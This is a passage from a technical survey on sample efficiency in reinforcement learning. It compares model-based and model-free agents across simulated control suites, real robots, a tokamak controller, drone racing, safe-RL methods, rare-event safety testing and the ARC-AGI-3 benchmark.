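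Such problems also occur outside special constructions. Of 1,000 problems with randomly generated dynamics of at most four pieces, 8.6% had best policies with more than 100 pieces. When Dong and colleagues designed the generator to produce more fluctuation, 68.7% had best policies with more than 1,000 pieces. However, they found no realistic task where a large enough network failed to match the best-known performance.

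A model can also be harder to learn than action values. Suppose a robot has to walk down a corridor past a television. Predicting its next observation includes predicting what the television will show, but the value of walking forward does not depend on that. Learning to predict the full observation may therefore take far more data than learning the action values.

### Using a model again when the reward changes

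A model of what follows each action remains correct when only the goal changes. Li, Wei and colleagues call this a notable advantage of model-based learning, because the agent can plan for a new task without going back to its data. Suppose the reward in the corridor moves from the right end to the left. An agent with a model of both moves can calculate the new best policy as soon as it knows the new reward, without taking another step. A model-free agent has to relearn its action values, because the old ones are still higher for going right.

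The theorem by Agarwal, Kakade and Yang suggests how large the saving can be, because their bound on the number of samples grows only logarithmically as the allowed chance of failure shrinks. To cover 1,000 reward functions chosen in advance with one set of samples, the learner can make the allowed chance of failure for each one 1,000 times smaller. With ten states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and an overall failure chance of 5%, this takes only about 65% more samples than a single task (with the constant inside the logarithm set to 1). Learning each task separately from new samples would take about 1,000 times as many as a single task.

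A model-free agent can make a similar saving if it has kept its transitions and can calculate the new reward for each of them. It can then replay them with the new rewards, which takes computation but no new practice. An agent that kept only its action values cannot do this.

Neither kind of agent can reuse information it never collected, and a model may also have discarded information that a new task needs. This is a risk with MuZero, whose latent state needs to represent only what affected the old task's rewards and values. DreamerV3's model is probably better suited to reuse because it also reconstructs the screen.

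### What remains unsettled about deep networks

The bounds for finite problems cannot explain how agents learn Atari games in two hours of play. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the optimal rate for an ε of 1 is about 37 million samples for each state-action pair. Even the loosest accuracy that Li, Wei and colleagues cover requires about 333 samples per pair. An agent in Atari 100k has only 100,000 steps across all states and actions. It can learn only because its network applies what it learned on one screen to others.

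The theorems on structured problems allow this kind of generalisation, but they assume that the true model belongs to a known set or that the dynamics are linear. Nobody can check the first assumption for a network trained on Atari screens, and the second is false. The proofs also omit many of the techniques that make recent agents efficient, such as resets, shifted images and self-predictive losses. They therefore do not establish whether a model-free deep network must need more experience than a model-based one. Dong and colleagues suspect that even the size of a network is too crude a measure of how hard a function is to learn, and suggest looking at the size of the network's weights and how its complexity changes during training.

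## Continuous control and physical robots

An Atari agent chooses among at most 18 joystick moves, but a robot has to set each motor to a value in a continuous range, often for a dozen or more joints at once, so it cannot compare all possible actions. Most agents for continuous control therefore train a policy network that outputs the motor settings directly. Researchers test these agents mainly on simulated bodies, such as a one-legged hopper or a humanoid. They use real machines much less often, because falls break parts and practice cannot run faster than real time.

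### Twenty simulated tasks on a small budget

Wang and colleagues compared four agents on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies with scores from 0 to 1,000. The agents received short lists of measurements, such as joint angles and speeds. They had 50,000 steps for each of the ten easy tasks and 100,000 for each of the ten hard ones. The last column gives the published means, and the other two are averages of the listed task scores:

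| Agent | Use of a model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Imagined training data | 696 | 300 | 517 |
| SAC | None | 793 | 304 | 552 |
| EfficientZero V2 | Search | 902 | 553 | 723 |
| TD-MPC2 | Search | 862 | 601 | 741 |

SAC, the model-free agent, did slightly better than DreamerV3. The two agents that search scored much higher than both, mostly because they did better on the hard tasks. In Hopper Stand, for example, SAC scored 4 and TD-MPC2 scored 808.

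The order of the top two is uncertain. The listed scores average 731 for TD-MPC2 and 727 for EfficientZero V2, a smaller difference than between the published means. EfficientZero V2 also had only three runs per task, and its score is exactly 795.4 in three tasks, which looks like a copying error.

With camera images as input and twice as many steps, the mean scores were 410 for DrQ-v2 (a model-free successor to DrQ), 499 for DreamerV3 and 726 for EfficientZero V2. The agent that uses search, EfficientZero V2, again scored well above the others. But SAC and DrQ-v2 lack the self-predictive loss and the resets that greatly helped BBF on Atari, so these results do not show how much lower a stronger model-free agent would score.

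TD-MPC2 searches differently from EfficientZero V2. At each step, it proposes many sequences of three actions, some random and some from its policy network. It estimates the return of each sequence as MuZero does, from the predicted rewards and the value of the last predicted state. It then proposes new sequences close to the best ones and repeats the process several times before choosing a sequence and carrying out its first action. According to Wang and colleagues, TD-MPC2 predicts 9,216 latent states for each decision, while EfficientZero V2 predicts 32.

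### Generated practice or more updates

The dispute over whether replay can match a model, which van Hasselt and colleagues began on Atari, also took place in continuous control. In 2019, Janner, Fu and colleagues introduced MBPO (model-based policy optimization) in *When to Trust Your Model*. MBPO trains several networks to predict the next state and reward, uses them to generate short rollouts from stored states, and trains SAC mostly on the results. In six tasks from OpenAI Gym, another suite of simulated bodies, it learned much faster than SAC alone.

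MBPO also makes about 20 updates per real step, while SAC normally makes one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, tested a model-free agent, REDQ, with the same number of updates. REDQ trains ten value networks on real transitions only. To limit overestimation, it picks two of the ten at random for each target and uses the lower estimate. On the Gym tasks they tested, REDQ learned about as much per real step as MBPO, with fewer weights and less running time, so more updates on real data could replace the model-generated data on those tasks.

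### When generated practice does harm

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, found that MBPO's advantage over SAC also depends on the benchmark suite. They ran both agents on six Gym tasks and 15 DeepMind Control Suite tasks. Both suites use the MuJoCo physics engine and have similar bodies and goals. MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six Gym tasks. With the same settings, it never improved on its random starting policy in six of the 15 Control Suite tasks (seven in their later paper). SAC learned in all six, and MBPO differs from SAC only in using generated data. ALM, a Dyna-style agent built on a different model-free algorithm, failed in the same way.

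The models were less accurate in the Control Suite. Their typical error fell well below 25% of the size of the predicted quantity in Gym, but stayed above 100% in the Control Suite's two hopper tasks, even on data the model had trained on. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then replaced the learned model with the simulator, which makes no errors. This allowed MBPO to learn in tasks where it had failed completely, but in four of the six tasks they tried, it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. They also tried tuning 174 combinations of settings on one or two of the failing tasks, and none worked reliably.

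Regularly resetting the policy and value networks helped MBPO in some tasks. In two tasks with a four-legged body, MBPO with resets outperformed SAC without them. But when both methods used resets, SAC did better in most tasks.

In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced much of the failure to two details of how MBPO trains its model. This contradicts their previous paper, where they called the gap between the suites fundamental.

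The main problem is that state changes and rewards can differ greatly in scale. MBPO's model predicts both together, and training reduces their combined error. Suppose a joint speed changes by about 10 per step and the reward is 0.5. If training sums the squared errors, a 10% error in the speed change adds 1 to the total, while predicting no reward at all adds only 0.25. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the model learned to predict rewards close to zero. Most of the agent's training data came from the model, so the agent learned that none of its actions would earn much reward.

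MBPO predicts the change from one state to the next instead of the next state itself. In the humanoid task, this made the predictions much less certain.

The repair rescales every target to a similar size and has the model predict the next state directly. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC in five of the seven tasks where it had failed, all except the two hopper tasks, and it kept its advantage in Gym. Neither change was enough on its own. Later agents built on MBPO are designed to filter out uncertain predictions, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two of them and found that they needed the same repair.

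This result does not fit easily with the test of a perfect model. A repaired model that still makes errors beat SAC in most of its tasks, while using the simulator as the model often did not, although the two tests used different sets of tasks. The result does show that at least part of the failure came from the design of one model, not from training on generated data in general. DreamerV3 supports this too, because it also trains on generated data and learns well in the Control Suite.

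### Prediction without rollouts

MR.Q, which Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trains its latent state to predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode ends, over a short sequence of real actions. It learns action values and a policy from that latent state with ordinary model-free updates, and doesn't use its predictions to generate simulated experience or to search. This extends the approach of SPR and BBF to continuous actions.

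A theorem helps explain why this might be enough. Suppose an agent calculates the value of an action as a weighted sum of fixed features. It can learn the weights from real transitions, or it can fit a linear model of the rewards and the next features and add up the rewards the model predicts. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, both methods reach the same values. Any lasting advantage must come from better features. The error in the values is small if the features predict rewards and later features well. The proof does not cover MR.Q, which calculates values with a neural network, but it is the reason for the agent's design.

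Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q on 118 tasks with the same settings throughout. After 500,000 steps per task, it had the highest average score in the Control Suite, ahead of TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, whether it learned from measurements or images. In Gym, it scored slightly below TD7, an earlier model-free agent. DreamerV3 did better on Atari, with 40 times as many weights as MR.Q, but failed to learn the Control Suite's dog and humanoid tasks at all.

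Removing the predictions made MR.Q worse in every suite. Its average fell by 0.56 in Gym, on a scale where the older model-free agent TD3 scores 1, and by 190 points out of 1,000 in the Control Suite. With images as input, it fell by only 70 points, which is surprising because a latent state should matter more there. The budget of 500,000 steps is at least five times what Wang and colleagues allowed with measurements as input, and at least two and a half times what they allowed with images. MR.Q's lead is therefore weak evidence about the smallest budgets.

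### Why adding search can make an agent worse

MR.Q learns a model that it could use for search. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q and left the rest almost unchanged. In a task where a humanoid has to stand, MR.Q's score fell by 757 points on a 1,000-point scale. TD-MPC2 gained 234 points from the same search in that task, although its model was no more accurate overall than MR.Q's.

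The damage comes from the value function. With search, the agent collects its experience using actions that the search picked, but its value targets still assume that the policy network will choose the next action. The agent rarely tries the policy network's actions, so it doesn't correct their values when they are too high. Because the search looks for high values, it then favors actions whose values are overestimated. Chang and colleagues found that overestimation rose sharply in nearly every task when they added search.

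Their agent MRS.Q trains ten value functions and uses the lowest of the ten estimates, both in its targets and in its search. The table gives average results after a million steps. Gym scores are relative to TD3, and the others are scores divided by 1,000. HumanoidBench is a suite of harder tasks for a simulated humanoid, with or without movable hands:

| Agent | Search | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
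|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimbaV2 | No | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search added | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| BMPC | Yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

SimbaV2 is a model-free agent whose gains come mainly from its network design. BMPC descends from TD-MPC2 and trains its policy network to imitate the search. No agent leads on every benchmark. The two agents without search, SimbaV2 and MR.Q, are far ahead of TD-MPC2 and BMPC in Gym and level with the best in the Control Suite, but they fall behind on the humanoid. MRS.Q has the highest average in three columns, though its leads over MR.Q in Gym and over TD-MPC2 on the humanoid without hands are within the uncertainty. Its lead is clear only on the humanoid with hands, which has the most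 joints to control. Even the crude addition of search helped MR.Q there.

Planning can be difficult even with a perfect model. Chang and colleagues give an example in which only one of ten actions is right at each step and any mistake ends the attempt. An agent that checks 1,000 random sequences of three actions has a 63% chance of including the right one. If the sequences are ten actions long, the chance falls to one in ten million. An agent with correct value estimates would succeed without search by taking the highest-valued action at each step.

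Reducing errors in the search seems to lower the amount of experience an agent needs. In *EfficientTDMPC*, Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) average the estimated return over several versions of the model and several plan lengths, so that a single bad prediction has less influence. They also penalize plans with uncertain returns when using the search to train the policy. They report that the agent reaches BMPC's final overall level with 57% fewer steps on HumanoidBench and the Control Suite, and they claim the best sample efficiency so far on both. No independent group has confirmed the claim.

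Model-free agents now need far fewer updates per step. According to *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026), MR.Q makes one update per step, and the researchers ran SimbaV2 with two. REDQ needed 20 updates per step. Better latent states and network designs now provide some of the sample efficiency that came from heavy replay in 2021.

### Learning to walk on a real robot

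A robot that makes 20 decisions a second would have to move for 14 hours without stopping to complete a million steps. The budget of 100,000 steps that Wang and colleagues used for hard tasks would take 83 minutes. In 2022, two groups showed that a real robot can learn to walk in about that time or less. One group used a world model and the other did not.

Wu, Escontrela and colleagues ran the Dreamer algorithm on physical robots in *DayDreamer*, which Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, use as their example from robotics. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine used a version of SAC in *A Walk in the Park*. Both groups used the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, and neither trained the walking policy in a simulator beforehand:

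| | DayDreamer | A Walk in the Park |
|---|---|---|
| Learning method | Policy trained on imagined rollouts | Model-free, with many updates per step |
| Real time | About 1 hour | About 20 minutes |
| Start | On its back | Standing |
| After a fall | The robot has to get up by itself | A separate controller stands it up |
| Result | Rolls over, stands up and walks | Walks on several surfaces, indoors and outdoors |

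The model-free robot learned in a third of the time, but its task was easier because it did not have to learn to roll over or stand up. Wu and colleagues also trained SAC on their own task. In the same hour, it learned to roll off its back but not to stand or walk, so the model made a clear difference under those conditions. Smith and colleagues' success with a close relative of SAC suggests that the details of the model-free method matter about as much as having a model. They made around 20 updates per step, regularised the value networks to make this workable, and restricted how far each joint could move from a standing pose. The restriction alone rules out many useless movements. Nobody has run both methods on the same robot with the same starting position, joint limits and help after falls.

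After DayDreamer's robot had learned to walk, the researchers began pushing it, and within ten minutes it learned to withstand the pushes or get back up quickly. In another experiment, a robot arm learned from camera images to move objects between two bins. This took about eight hours, because the robot received a reward only when it grasped or placed an object.

### Demonstrations and human corrections

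Robots can learn more precise tasks in a similar time if people help them. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues introduced HIL-SERL, a model-free system that learned to insert computer memory, assemble a car dashboard and fit a timing belt, among other tasks. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the real robot, and the final policies succeeded almost every time.

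Before training, a person records 20 to 30 demonstrations by steering the robot's arm, and labels images to train a network that recognises success and gives the reward. During training, the person watches and takes over when the robot is about to fail. The agent stores these corrections and learns from them along with its own attempts. The person intervenes less as the robot improves.

Luo and colleagues tested how much the result depends on this help. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the comparison tasks. With about 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it did much worse than the full system and failed completely at the dashboard task. Human guidance therefore provides successes that the agent would take far too long to find by chance.

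With practice, HIL-SERL roughly doubled the average success rate of policies that only imitated people, using a similar amount of human data, and completed tasks 1.8 times as fast. The robot can find quicker movements than people showed it because the reward favours finishing early. The one to two and a half hours of practice are the time needed to improve a skill that people have partly taught, not the time a robot would need to find the skill alone.

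Later systems start with even more human data. *ConRFT* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) began with a large network already trained on recorded robot movements, and added demonstrations and corrections for each new task. After 45 to 90 minutes of practice, the network succeeded in 96.3% of attempts on average over eight tasks. The company Physical Intelligence used a similar combination for its model π*0.6 in late 2025. It reported that learning from practice and corrections more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of its hardest jobs, such as making espresso. In both cases, the time spent on the final task leaves out most of the experience behind the result.

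### Moving practice into a simulator

Engineers can also replace practice on a real robot with practice in a simulator, a model that the designer supplies and the policy does not consult when acting. The agent can crash in the simulator as often as necessary. Wang and colleagues cite a controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of many shapes in a robot hand. At 20 decisions a second, one real hand would need about two months of nonstop practice.

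In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) used this approach to control a tokamak, a fusion research machine that holds a very hot gas, or plasma, in place with magnetic fields. The tokamak, TCV in Switzerland, has 19 magnetic coils, and the controller sets their voltages 10,000 times a second. Each experiment lasts only a few seconds, and a plasma that touches the wall can damage the machine. The researchers trained a model-free agent in a physics simulator and then ran the finished policy on the tokamak without any practice there. The policy held the plasma in a range of shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

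To allow for what the simulator left out, the designers varied uncertain properties of the plasma during training, so that the policy could not rely on exact values, and penalised the policy for entering conditions that the simulator represented poorly. They also had a conventional controller create the plasma before the learned policy took over. The method was still less accurate than the best conventional control in some respects. In *Towards Practical Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Magnetic Control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) list lasting errors in the plasma current and long training times for each new task among the method's drawbacks. Their changes improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation and cut training time to a third or less.

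*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that improved with a small amount of real flight data. The researchers first trained its policy with PPO for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on a desktop computer. They then flew the real drone for about 50 seconds in total and measured how its position estimates and movements differed from the simulation. They added these differences to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

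Swift raced against three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track, and won 15 of 25 races. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower. Human pilots can often keep flying after a crash if the drone still works, but Swift had not been trained to recover from one. Its camera system also depended on the track looking much as it had when the researchers collected their data, so a change in the lighting could have made it fail.

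## Tasks where practice is rare, costly or impossible

The robots, drone and plasma controller in the previous section could all practise, either on the real machine or in a simulator. Some important tasks offer much less practice. Engineers cannot fully rehearse the first landing on a distant planet, and power grid operators may see a complete grid failure only once in their careers.

According to one argument, only an agent with foresight can do such tasks well:

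1. An agent without foresight learns what an action is worth only from outcomes it has met in training.
2. Learning this way takes many trials.
3. Some important tasks allow few trials or none.
4. Competence at those tasks therefore requires foresight.

### What the argument assumes

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote in his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) that reinforcement learning requires "insane amounts of trials", a point he has often made. He compares machines with a teenager, who can learn to drive in about 20 hours. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), the best self-driving systems of the time needed millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of trials in virtual environments, and still drove less reliably than people.

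Rewards carry little information. LeCun (2022) estimated a few bits for some samples, compared with millions of bits per sample for a system that learns to predict video. This is a good reason for an agent to learn to predict, but it doesn't show that the agent must plan when it acts. BBF, for example, learns to predict but chooses every move without looking ahead.

An agent can also learn to judge actions whose real outcomes it has never experienced. A network can rate an untried action by how closely it resembles actions it has tried. A driving agent that receives a penalty for every near miss can learn to keep its distance without ever crashing. DreamerV3 learns from outcomes that its world model generated, and the tokamak controller, which does not plan ahead, worked on the real machine after practising only in a simulator.

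An agent therefore does not strictly need foresight to do a task it cannot practise. But it must get information about the consequences of its actions from somewhere else, such as a model, a simulator, a different task or a person.

If the original argument is right, a system trained only by trial and error could not become good at disabling a power grid unless somebody let it practise. People may find this reassuring, because whoever controls the system's practice also limits its skills. But the same system would be unprepared for its first total blackout if it were running the grid, which may worry them.

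### How many trials a rare event takes

Suppose an outcome has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on each trial. The chance of meeting it at least once in n trials is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

An agent needs 29,956 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 outcome at least once. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed for a 95% chance is 3 divided by the outcome's chance per trial. An Atari agent whose games last 1,000 steps plays only 100 games in its two hours, so it has about a 1% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in one game in 10,000.

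An agent that has seen a rare outcome once still can't accurately estimate the average return of the action that caused it. Suppose action A always returns 1. Action B usually returns 1.01, but once in 10,000 tries it causes a disaster that lowers the return by 1,000. B's average return is about 0.91, so A is better. If the agent tries B 1,000 times, it has a 90% chance of seeing no disaster, and it will then rate B at 1.01 and prefer it. If it sees one disaster in those tries, it will rate B at 0.01, which is far too low. The agent needs about 50,000 tries of B to tell with reasonable confidence that A is better, and those tries would cause about five disasters.

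An agent that already knew the size and chance of the disaster could calculate the right answer without trying B. An agent without foresight could also get the right answer if its designer had forbidden B. Airline checklists work like that rule, since a pilot can follow one in an emergency without working out why each step is there.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to prove that a finished system is safe. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles of driving it would take to show that self-driving cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show this with 95% confidence, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. If one death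 occurred, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles.

A system that looks ahead must also meet this requirement. A car that plans every move could still plan badly in a situation that comes up once in 100 million miles, and its developers would be no more likely to notice in testing than if the car didn't plan. This makes it hard to approve a high-stakes system based on its record alone.

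LeCun's teenager would cover 600 miles in twenty hours of practice at 30 miles an hour. At the average rate, the chance of a fatal crash over that distance is about 1 in 150,000, so nearly every new driver learns to avoid fatal crashes without having had one. This fits the view that people can predict consequences they have never encountered, though new drivers also have an instructor, traffic rules and years of experience with moving objects.

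### What a model can predict about an unseen event

A model learns from the same experience as the rest of the agent, so it doesn't automatically make up for a lack of practice. If the model is a table of outcomes with no entry for an event, neither planning nor imagined rollouts will reveal that event. A neural network will still make a prediction, but its predictions for that situation have never been corrected and may be badly wrong.

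A learned model can help with a rare event if it can combine what it has learned from more common ones. Suppose the road is icy on one trip in 100, and a pedestrian steps out in front of the car on one trip in 100. If the two are independent, they occur together on one trip in 10,000. In 1,000 trips, the agent can expect ten icy roads and ten pedestrians, but it has only about a 10% chance of meeting both together. A model that has learned separately how ice affects braking and how pedestrians move can combine them to predict that the car will need to slow down earlier.

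Sun and colleagues proved this advantage for factored problems, but it depends on the parts behaving the same way together as they do alone. If pedestrians walk in the road when the pavement is icy, the model's prediction will be wrong, and its training data would not have revealed the error.

Designers can also give the agent known rules, such as the formula for a car's stopping distance. This is the car's speed squared, divided by twice the product of the friction coefficient and gravitational acceleration. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car stops in about 14 metres on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and in about 98 metres on ice with a coefficient of 0.1. An agent with this formula can calculate the stopping distance on ice without having driven on it. It is still hard to predict things that nobody has a formula for, such as what a pedestrian will do.

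### Counting accidents during practice

When practice is possible but mistakes are harmful, the number of accidents during training matters more than the number of steps. A learned model can reduce accidents by letting the agent learn in fewer real steps and by helping it avoid actions that the model predicts will end badly. Suppose an agent breaks a safety rule on 2% of its steps until it has learned a task. It breaks the rule 20,000 times if it learns in a million steps, and 2,000 times if it learns in 100,000. Using the model to predict violations could also lower the 2% rate.

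In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) combine both in an agent built on MBPO, which trains on short rollouts from a learned model. They assume that once a disaster becomes unavoidable, it happens within H steps. A car going too fast to stop, for example, will hit the wall within a few seconds. The agent treats an unsafe state as permanent and gives itself a penalty C at every step after reaching it.

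The penalty has to be large enough that the worst safe future is better than the best doomed one. The worst safe future pays the lowest reward, r_min, at every step. The best doomed future pays the highest reward, r_max, for H steps and −C at every step after that. Comparing the two discounted sums gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.11 is enough if disaster follows within 10 steps, and 1.8 is enough for 100 steps. For 1,000 steps, the penalty has to exceed 23,000. With a penalty that large, the agent avoids an action, however high its ordinary reward, if the model wrongly predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance of immediate disaster. The method therefore suits dangers that appear shortly before the disaster. In simulated control tasks, Thomas and colleagues report that it earned competitive rewards with fewer safety violations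 than the methods they compared it with.

*SafeDreamer* (2023) adapts the Dreamer design. Each real step returns a cost as well as a reward, and the agent learns one critic for each. The policy trains on imagined rollouts to earn a high value of

reward − λ × cost

Here λ is a weight that rises when the agent's safety violations exceed a set limit. Suppose one route earns a reward of 10 with four expected violations, and another earns 8 with one. If λ is 0, the agent prefers the first route. If λ is 1, it prefers the second, because the routes are then worth 6 and 7. In the real environment, SafeDreamer can act using its trained policy or an online planner that weighs reward and safety.

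The SafeDreamer paper reports nearly zero cost, a measure of safety violations, for trained agents on a range of simulated tasks. But the agent can still have accidents while it learns. SafeDreamer first fills its buffer using a random policy, which takes no care to avoid anything, and it learns what to avoid by incurring costs. This is acceptable for a robot that bumps into soft obstacles, but not for tasks where a single violation would be fatal.

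Agents can avoid accidents in training by learning from recordings instead of driving. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) fits DreamerV3's world model to logged driving data and trains a driving policy on rollouts that include safety estimates, with guidance from a network trained on images and text. However, recordings of careful drivers contain few crashes, so the world model gets little data on what happens after a serious mistake. That network's guidance could fill part of this gap, because people have described many accidents that the recorded drivers never had.

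In high-stakes work, these methods are useful where a limited number of small accidents is acceptable. They are less reassuring where any accident is unacceptable, because the model needs some source of information about danger. Limiting an agent's own practice also may not limit its skill, since the policy in VLM-SAFE gets its practice from records of what others did.

### Making rare dangers common

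If a simulator can already produce a dangerous event, engineers can make the event happen more often. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* by training the vehicles around a self-driving car to make dangerous moves when those moves were most likely to test it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning worked poorly for training surrounding vehicles to challenge an automated car, because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and teaches them nothing about causing a crash. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful states from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then tested a real automated car on physical test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles. Their method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

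A test with unusually aggressive traffic would normally make the car look more dangerous than it is. Feng and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each result according to how likely it would have been in normal traffic. If the simulator raises the chance of a crash from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, each crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The average stays correct, and estimating the crash rate to within about 10% takes about 900 trials instead of the roughly one million needed in ordinary simulation.

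The weights are only as accurate as the data on normal traffic. If drivers cut in three times as often as they do in the recordings, the estimate will be about a third of what it should be. Neither kind of simulation includes dangers that nobody recorded or imagined.

The method also tests the car without improving it, because the agents that learn are the surrounding vehicles. Developers could train the car against them, but the published speed-up is for evaluation. That speed-up is still encouraging for high-stakes systems, because it makes it much faster to find out how a system handles known dangers before anyone relies on it.

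### Facing an unfamiliar game

Skills learned on a task that is easy to practise might also carry over to one the agent has never practised. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of 135 turn-based games to test this. Each game has several levels, played on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys and, in some games, click on a cell or undo a move. The player is not told the rules or the goal, and the designers avoided resemblances to existing video games.

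Only actions that affect the game count. A system may reason or use tools between actions without any penalty, so the benchmark measures interaction and ignores computation, as a test of sample efficiency should. The score for a completed level is

(human actions / system's actions)²

with the ratio limited to 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human reference gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count more than earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15. A system that completes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions, and then gets stuck, scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 × 25%, or 10%.

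Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. The human reference for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The designers kept a game if at least two people finished it. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, though many participants did not.

The designers set a limit for random play of one success in 10,000 attempts at a level, though some easy opening levels exceed it. At that limit, a random player would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of solving the level at least once. People who finished a whole game typically took about eight minutes.

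When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best general-purpose AI systems scored below 1%. Six months later, the best score was close to the maximum:

| System | Tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

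The harness is the software that connects a system to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every provider and lets the system keep notes between moves. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the system's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Its 62.7% with the Standard harness is more useful for comparing providers, while the 99.9% better indicates what Astra can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

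OpenAI itself ran the test in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, with settings similar to the Provider Adapter. The title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) refers to a tripling, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This took a lot of computation. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

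Astra also seems to have predicted consequences. Its notes recorded objects, rules and planned moves in its own compact notation. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze, extended the program when it met moving guards, and compared its predictions with what happened. This supports part of the argument about easily available practice, because the system that needed the fewest trials was building explicit models and planning with them. But it scored 96.7% with its reasoning setting at "none" in the Provider Adapter, so long deliberation before each move wasn't essential. It could still write notes in that setting, though, and the score doesn't show how much planning they involved.

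It is unclear how unfamiliar the games were to the systems. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers had trained their systems, deliberately or not, on many puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. It cites a Gemini model that used the benchmark's numbering of colours without being told it. *ARC-AGI-3* became public before some of the later systems in the table were finished, so their developers could have trained them on similar games.

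The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes an independent test that fits this suspicion. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The test can't show what data Anthropic used, and it didn't include Astra.

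Skill developed on a few games may not transfer to others. The ARC Prize Foundation had researchers hand-build a software harness using three of the public games, then tested it on different games. With the harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0% in another.

ARC-AGI-3 also does not reproduce the conditions of a task that allows only one attempt. Its games are deterministic, some have an undo key, and a wrong move only adds a few extra actions. A system can safely press every key once to see what it does, which would be reckless in the control room of a power station. ARC Prize notes that the benchmark lacks the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

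Even so, Astra learned the private games without practising them beforehand, and in fewer actions than most of the people who completed them. If skills carry over this well from tasks that are easy to practise, restricting practice at a dangerous task may not keep a system from becoming good at it. The same result is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to use such systems in emergencies, but there is no evidence yet about emergencies in which exploring is itself dangerous.

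### What a general agent must have learned

Skill that carries over to many goals might require a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment behaves, whatever its design or training. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can recover the model from them.

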